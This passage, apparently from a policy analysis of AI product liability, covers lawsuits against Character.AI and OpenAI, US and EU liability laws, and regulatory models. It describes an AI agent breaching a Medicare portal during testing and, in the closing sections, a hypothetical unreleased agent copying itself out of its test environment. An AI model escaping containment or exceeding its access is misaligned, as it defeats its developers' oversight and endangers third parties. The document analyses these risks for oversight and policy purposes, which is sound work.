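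The ruling on Google matters for any developer whose model runs inside another company's product. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing infrastructure for the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that, if that is true, Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because it had substantially participated in building its models into the app.

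In July 2025 Conway refused to let the companies appeal before trial, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. On 7 January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The case ended without a finding that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

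### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. In its answer, OpenAI mainly disputes causation. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

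Neither fact would decide the case. California courts require the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in causing the harm, not the only cause. A jury could also find that the chatbot often gave good advice but that its design made the other conversations dangerous.

On 3 February 2026 a judge combined *Raine* with 11 other cases for joint management, over the Raine family's objection. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused arguments over whether the claims were legally sound until a new judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side. These procedural rulings do not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective.

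Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in federal court over a man who killed his mother and himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the case, deciding only that it did not have to wait for a similar one in a state court. The headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* makes this sound like a defeat on the substance, which the judge did not rule on.

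People harmed by a ChatGPT user have brought the claims most like the hospital patient's. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI for allegedly feeding the delusions of her former boyfriend, who then harassed her. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the theory that applies when someone lends a car to an obviously drunk driver.

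OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is strong if each of his questions looked innocent on its own, but it would be much weaker if the company's monitoring had flagged him. Basing liability on what a developer knew has an awkward side effect, because a developer that monitors its users learns more about their plans and may be easier to blame.

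States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida's attorney general in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October. In the October cases, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state can bring such a case without proving that the product caused a particular person's death, which avoids the causation problem in *Raine*. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Product liability normally covers only products that a company has supplied to others, so a claim over an unreleased model that breaks into a stranger's computers would need another legal basis.

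### Harmful words or a harmful design?

Developers also argue that these cases punish speech. A commentary from AEI, a free-market research institute, argues that *Garcia* was about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, even though the lawyers carefully described those words as a design. The commentary relies on a 2011 Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment protects video games.

An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), supports the developers. Two people became critically ill after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. The judges ruled that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, because they feared that publishers would otherwise avoid useful subjects. They suggested that it might cover software that fails to work.

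The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* applies the same concern to chatbots. If developers face broad liability for advice that later leads to harm, they will restrict some of the answers people find most useful, perhaps including answers about medicine and law. A jury that sees only the injured person would not see this loss.

The claimants reply that they are suing over conduct. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in the Florida State case argues the First Amendment does not protect what OpenAI did. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

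The distinction works well for some features. A court can order a company to verify ages or end conversations about self-harm without judging anyone's opinions. The distinction is harder to apply to the hospital attack, where the "defect" would be that the model gave a criminal accurate technical instructions.

Developers might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for material that other people supply, such as a user's post on a social network. This defence looks weak because a chatbot writes its own answers, and according to National Law Review it is highly unlikely to succeed. A defence-side article, Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), describes the role of both Section 230 and the First Amendment as unsettled. It predicts that even if both defences fail, the ordinary requirements of injury, causation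 and a feasible alternative design will still limit claims.

### Two bills for claimants, and some for developers

Legislators could settle whether AI is a product without waiting for appeals. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 30 September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. Parents can sue the maker if such a car injures their child.

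The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court on four grounds:

- a defective design
- a failure to warn
- a broken promise about the product (an "express warranty")
- a product that was defective or unreasonably dangerous

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If a bank put an unmodified chatbot on its website, any liability would therefore usually stay with the developer. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January.

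In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states to copy. It covers fewer AI models than the AI LEAD Act but is much more detailed. A frontier model would be a product even if the developer provides it as a service, and the developer would be its manufacturer. The developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

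If someone else substantially altered the model, that person would become the manufacturer instead. The developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen the alteration and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers know that some users will remove the safeguards and so could rarely avoid liability by pointing to the removal.

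Every company whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm would be liable for all of it. If a bankrupt start-up had built the tool the criminal used, the patient could collect the full amount from the developer, provided the developer had also contributed to the harm. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to their customers.

The model bill also addresses the risk that liability will discourage safety testing. If a developer's tests cannot rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons, the results are evidence that the developer knew of the danger, so its lawyers might prefer that it had not tested. Under the bill, courts would consider whether the testing was adequate when deciding whether a model was defective. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could presume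 against the developer on the matters they should have covered.

But that assumption would apply only to the defect. To prove causation, the patient would still have to show that a safer model would have prevented the attack.

Some bills would protect developers instead. Under Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, a frontier developer that had published its safety plans would not be liable for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer could then owe damages to one paralysed patient but not to the victims of a pandemic it had negligently helped to cause. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish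 certain technical information. The rationale is that trained professionals can check a tool's answers, which does not apply to a teenager talking to a chatbot.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the company that develops it as the manufacturer. The 1985 directive left unclear whether software was a product. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so models already on sale by then generally stay under the old ones. The new directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

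A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Because the company usually holds the evidence, a court can order it to disclose relevant documents once the claimant has made a plausible case. Judges must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. In some situations they must also presume part of the claim:

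| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence that the court ordered | A defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

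The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The second ties liability to the AI Act, because breaking the Act's rules for high-risk systems could count as breaking a mandatory safety rule. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, which also delays this help for claimants.

The hospital patient would have several advantages in Europe. If the model was defective, the criminal's part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owed her. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which would help claimants like those suing OpenAI. But only individuals can claim, so the hospital would need another law to recover its own losses. The directive's preamble also says that information is not a product, so developers could make much the same argument as they do in American courts, that the harm came from the content of the model's output.

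Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so in a country that misses the deadline, a claimant would have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people who sued over someone's fault instead of a defective product, for example after a hiring program unfairly rejected them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were already sufficient. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal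 because it did not expect the Parliament and the member states to agree. A rejected job applicant, who has lost income but suffered no injury, therefore still depends on national law, which varies between member states.

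## Combining approval, standards and liability

In Europe, a developer that breaks the AI Act's safety rules may find it harder to defend itself in court, so product-safety rules there can strengthen liability. But a regulator's approval can weaken liability if it stops injured people from suing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval and liability coexist in many industries, though with some friction.

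### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery while a doctor was using it to widen the artery, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval barred his claims that the catheter's design and label were unsafe.

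The ruling rests on a clause in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which stops states from adding to or departing from the federal safety requirements for a device. The Court decided that a jury can impose a requirement just as a legislature can. A jury that blames a company for not making its catheter stronger is in effect demanding a different design from the one the FDA approved. The majority also thought juries were badly placed to choose a design, because they see the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped.

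The ruling covers only devices that have passed the FDA's full review, and most devices reach the market by an easier route. Patients can still sue under state law if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

Congress had never passed a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices when the Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* in 2009. Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, had lost her forearm in 2000 after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of this danger but did not forbid that method of injection. The Court voted six to three to uphold her award of about $7 million. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not obey both the jury and the FDA, but an FDA rule allowed it to strengthen a warning at once and ask for approval afterwards.

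The two rules affect what a company does when it discovers a new danger. Suppose a warning would cost the company $20 million in lost sales but prevent $50 million of injuries. A drug maker that doesn't warn patients can expect to pay for many of those injuries, so the warning is probably cheaper. The maker of an approved device must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but patients can rarely sue it for leaving out a warning that the agency did not require. Its main reason to warn patients is the risk of a penalty, which the FDA cannot impose if it never learns of the danger.

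Liability can also distort what companies report. A company may hesitate to disclose a danger because the admission could help earlier victims win their cases, or it may list so many minor risks that doctors stop reading the label.

In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a drug maker can defeat a claim over a missing warning by showing that the FDA would have rejected the warning, but only if the company had fully informed the agency of the reasons for it. A similar rule would suit AI, since people often discover what a model can do only after its release. A developer could rely on a regulator's decision only if it had disclosed what it knew.

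### A model with three tools

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) uses a mathematical model to work out when to use approval, later withdrawal and liability. In the model, a company has a new product that is either good or bad for society, but nobody knows which. The company pays for experiments, and everyone can see the results, which raise or lower the estimated chance that the product is good. The company abandons the product if the estimate falls far enough, and the product goes on sale if it rises far enough. Sales then provide more evidence, and the product leaves the market if the estimate drops too low.

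The best policy therefore sets three thresholds: for giving up, starting sales and withdrawing the product. It requires more confidence to start sales than to continue them, because experiments before sale can reduce uncertainty without exposing the public to the product.

The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would skip the experiments, start selling at once and never stop. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies. Under liability, the company pays a charge for as long as a bad product stays on sale. Under withdrawal regulation, officials decide when sales must end. Under approval, which they call authorisation, officials also decide when sales may begin, but the company still decides when to give up testing.

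Making the company pay for all the harm can be a mistake, because it may then withhold a product that would benefit society on average. Suppose a good product is worth $100 million a month to society, of which the company earns $40 million. A bad product also earns the company $40 million but does $240 million of harm to other people, for a net loss of $200 million. Ignoring what people might learn from further sales, society gains on average if the product has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. If the company must pay for the full $240 million of harm, it gains $40 million from a good product and loses $200 million on a bad one, so it will sell only if that chance is above five-sixths.

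Halving the charge to $120 million cuts the company's loss on a bad product to $80 million and brings its threshold back to two-thirds. But the company's stake in the outcome is now only 40 percent of society's, and it still pays the whole cost of the experiments. It therefore tests too little and abandons or launches some products too soon.

The best combination depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the company:

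- If the company captures most of the benefit, Henry and colleagues recommend setting the approval and withdrawal thresholds at the levels that are best for society, and adding liability. Approval alone would encourage the company to keep testing a poor product in the hope of a lucky run of results, because it would bear none of the harm if the product got through.
- If other people get much of the benefit, they recommend dropping liability and making approval and withdrawal more lenient, so that the company has enough reason to keep testing.

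By this reasoning, approval should block lawsuits, as in *Riegel*, only for products with large benefits that the company cannot charge for. Henry and colleagues give COVID-19 vaccines as an example, since several governments promised to protect the manufacturers from liability. They also cite evidence that lawsuits drove Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, off the American market in 1983. Pregnant women then went without a useful drug for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

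### When withdrawal comes too late

Applying this model of approval and liability directly to the most capable AI systems would be dangerous, because several of its assumptions do not hold for them. Frontier systems seem to belong in the same category as vaccines, because scientists and other users get large benefits that developers cannot charge for. The model would therefore favour lenient approval, no liability, and withdrawing a system if something went wrong.

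The main version of the model assumes that a bad product does harm at a steady rate and that the harm stops when sales stop. These assumptions roughly fit a hosted chatbot that gives poor medical advice, since its developer can correct or remove it. They don't fit an AI system that helps someone release a virus. If a product can do $50 billion of damage in its first week, withdrawing it in the second week prevents very little of the harm, so the regulator needs more evidence before release. Withdrawal helps even less if the developer has published the weights.

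*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities, such as company mergers, that a regulator can reverse only at a cost. It identifies conditions under which the regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. Such a promise gives a company certainty, but it would be unwise for an AI model that customers can make more dangerous by connecting it to new tools.

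Experiments in Henry and colleagues' model cost money but do not hurt anyone, whereas OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal during training and testing. Everyone in the model sees the test results, while AI developers can keep theirs private. The company in the model can always pay the liability charge, which no AI developer could do after a pandemic. Its product also stays the same, so evidence about the product never goes out of date.

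These differences mostly strengthen the case for acting before release, or even before internal use. They matter much less for ordinary failures of hosted AI systems, where the developer can pay for the harm and withdrawal works. The model's result that heavy liability could discourage useful products deserves more weight there.

### Does a safe harbour buy safety?

A safe harbour is a law that protects a company from lawsuits if it meets a set standard. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney proposed one for AI in California, in a bill called SB 813. Under the original version, the state attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

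Supporters saw this as a fair exchange. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presents the protection as a reward for developers that work on safety early and voluntarily. A group of academics and other AI experts argued that independent organisations could update standards faster than legislators can rewrite a law.

Opponents thought the bill gave companies too much protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death. Companies might also avoid looking for faults, since knowing about them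 could make the harm seem intentional.

The analysis also warns that certifiers would compete for customers and could lower their standards to attract them. The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

The state's association of trial lawyers for consumers made the more basic objection that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, so immunity would matter most when the standard was bad. That argument leaves out the value of certainty, since even a careful developer may have to pay for a long trial and could wrongly lose. But a law could reduce that risk without protecting careless developers.

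Whether the exchange makes people safer depends on what developers would do without it. In the earlier hospital example, a developer facing full liability would pay for filters and monitoring, leaving $2 million of expected harm. If certification required only filters, the developer could save $1.5 million by dropping the monitoring, but expected harm would double to $4 million. If victims could almost never trace an attack to a model, however, the developer might take no precautions without certification, and requiring filters would cut expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. A safe harbour is therefore most useful where the threat of lawsuits is weak, provided the certifier is strict.

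After the committee's review in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with contrary evidence. This offered developers little, because a person suing for negligence must already prove carelessness. By January 2026 the bill's main provisions no longer protected developers from lawsuits. The trade association TechNet, which had also opposed the original version, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

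Legislators repeatedly narrowed SB 813. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June 2026 version that would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no commission. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

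The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving expert auditors. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore use a good audit as evidence that it was careful, which gives it a modest reason to seek one, but the victim can answer that the auditor missed something.

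Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have required less of developers in return for protection from liability, because no outside organisation would have had to certify the model. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

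### Lawsuits under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, limits the liability of licensed evaluators but has no safe harbour for developers. If a model that an evaluator had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the evaluator only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

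Without this protection, few firms might agree to evaluate models, because a small firm could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar attack. But the protection also removes one of the evaluators' reasons to be careful. Fathom praises the bill for creating evaluators who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", though they would answer mainly to the regulator that can revoke their licences, and hardly at all to victims. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

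On catastrophic risk, the July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose information, undergo outside audits or report incidents. But it would spare several kinds of state law, including general laws that do not single out AI developers and laws that protect minors from AI.

Most private lawsuits would therefore continue. The hospital patient could still sue for negligence or a defective product, because both claims rest on general law. The Raine family's claims would survive for the same reason, and the exception for minors might also help them. But California could probably no longer fine a developer for breaking its published safety plan, because the duty to follow the plan comes from a state law written for AI developers.

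Some cases would be harder to predict. Suppose victims of a cyberattack argue that the developer should have warned the public about its model's hacking ability. The developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that a jury verdict would impose a new duty to disclose information. The exception for general laws should defeat that argument, but the developer could spend years litigating it. The exception would not cover a state law that made only frontier developers strictly liable. Such a law might still survive, because paying for harm is different from disclosing information, undergoing an audit or reporting an incident.

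Trahan's later revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. To avoid disputes over what else the Act might override, Congress could state explicitly that it does not affect claims for compensation.

### Three cases under four regimes

Applying each regime alone to the same three cases shows most clearly how they differ. In the first case, a man confides in a chatbot for months, and its replies contribute to his suicide. In the second, criminals use a released model to break into thousands of companies and cause $1 billion of losses. In the third, an unreleased AI agent copies itself from a test environment to outside computers and runs there for two days before the developer's staff notice.

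| | Death of one user | Billion-dollar cyberattack | Escape during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before release, the developer tests how the chatbot answers people in distress, and a regulator judges the results | Before release, the developer tests the model's hacking ability and safeguards, and a regulator judges the results | Nobody has to act, unless the law also requires approval for training or internal use |
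| Licensing | Before the company operates, officials check how it handles dangerous conversations; after the death, they can inspect its records | Before the company operates, officials check its security and monitoring; after the attack, they can suspend its licence if its records show a breach | Before training, officials check how the company will contain the model; after the escape, the company reports it and officials inspect the logs |
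| Product-safety rules | Before sale, the developer checks the chatbot against a standard; after the death, an authority examines the chats and can order changes | Before release, the developer assesses its own safeguards; after the attack, an authority can restrict the model if the evidence shows a serious risk | Usually nobody has to act, because the model is not yet on the market |
| Liability | After the death, the family sues, using the chats as evidence | After the attack, victims sue if they can trace the model and prove their claims | After the escape, the owners of the outside computers sue if they suffered a loss, using the developer's logs |
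| Who pays for the harm? | The developer, if the family wins; otherwise the family | Mostly the victims and their insurers | The developer, if the owners win; mostly the public, if the escape leads to a catastrophe |

Only liability compensates victims. Regulators can prevent harm or punish a company, but a fine usually goes to the government.

Liability works best in the case of the man's suicide. His family knows which chatbot he used, the chats are available, and a large developer can afford the damages. A regulator would find it harder to learn from his death because, as with Vioxx and heart attacks, only a comparison of many users could show whether the chatbot raises the risk of suicide. The family has to show only what caused his death, though that can still be hard.

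Safety rules can make the family's case easier. A California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company ignored its procedure, the family would have clear evidence of a failure. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, another California law, AB 316, stops a company from arguing that it is not responsible because the AI acted autonomously. The FRONTIER Act would add little here, because its definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

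For the cyberattack, prevention matters more. Many victims would never learn which model the criminals had used, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. Even if all the victims won, OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would cover less than a third of the damage. California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.1% of the loss. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators cut it from $10 million in the original draft.

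Regulators could require stronger safeguards before they approve or license a model for release, and testers can measure hacking ability better than most other dangers. A licence could also require the developer to keep records that help police and victims trace an attack, which would make lawsuits more effective. Neither the safeguards nor the records would help much if the criminals had downloaded an open-weight model.

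Even the FRONTIER Act might not treat this attack as a catastrophe. The July version requires more than $1 billion of property damage, excludes falls in share prices, and does not count help that the attackers could have found publicly. The developer and the government could spend weeks arguing about the total damage.

Approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent the escape, but a licence could require the developer to have a sealed test environment and a way to monitor the agent in place before training began. The July bill would require the developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt, while California's law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury.

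The July bill's emergency orders could also halt further development and internal use. Unless an order said otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the escaped model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would not stop a copy already running on a stranger's computer, so officials would need the owner's help to find it and shut it down.

Liability is weak here unless the escape does measurable damage. The owners of the outside computers might claim only the cost of cleaning them, perhaps a few thousand dollars, even if the escape nearly caused a disaster. They would also depend on the developer to discover the escape and tell them.

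A duty to report would solve that problem, but if victims could use the report in court, the developer's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. Congress could keep the report out of lawsuits while letting victims obtain the original logs. After an air crash, American law similarly bars lawyers from using the accident board's conclusions in a claim for damages but lets them use the facts that its investigators collected.
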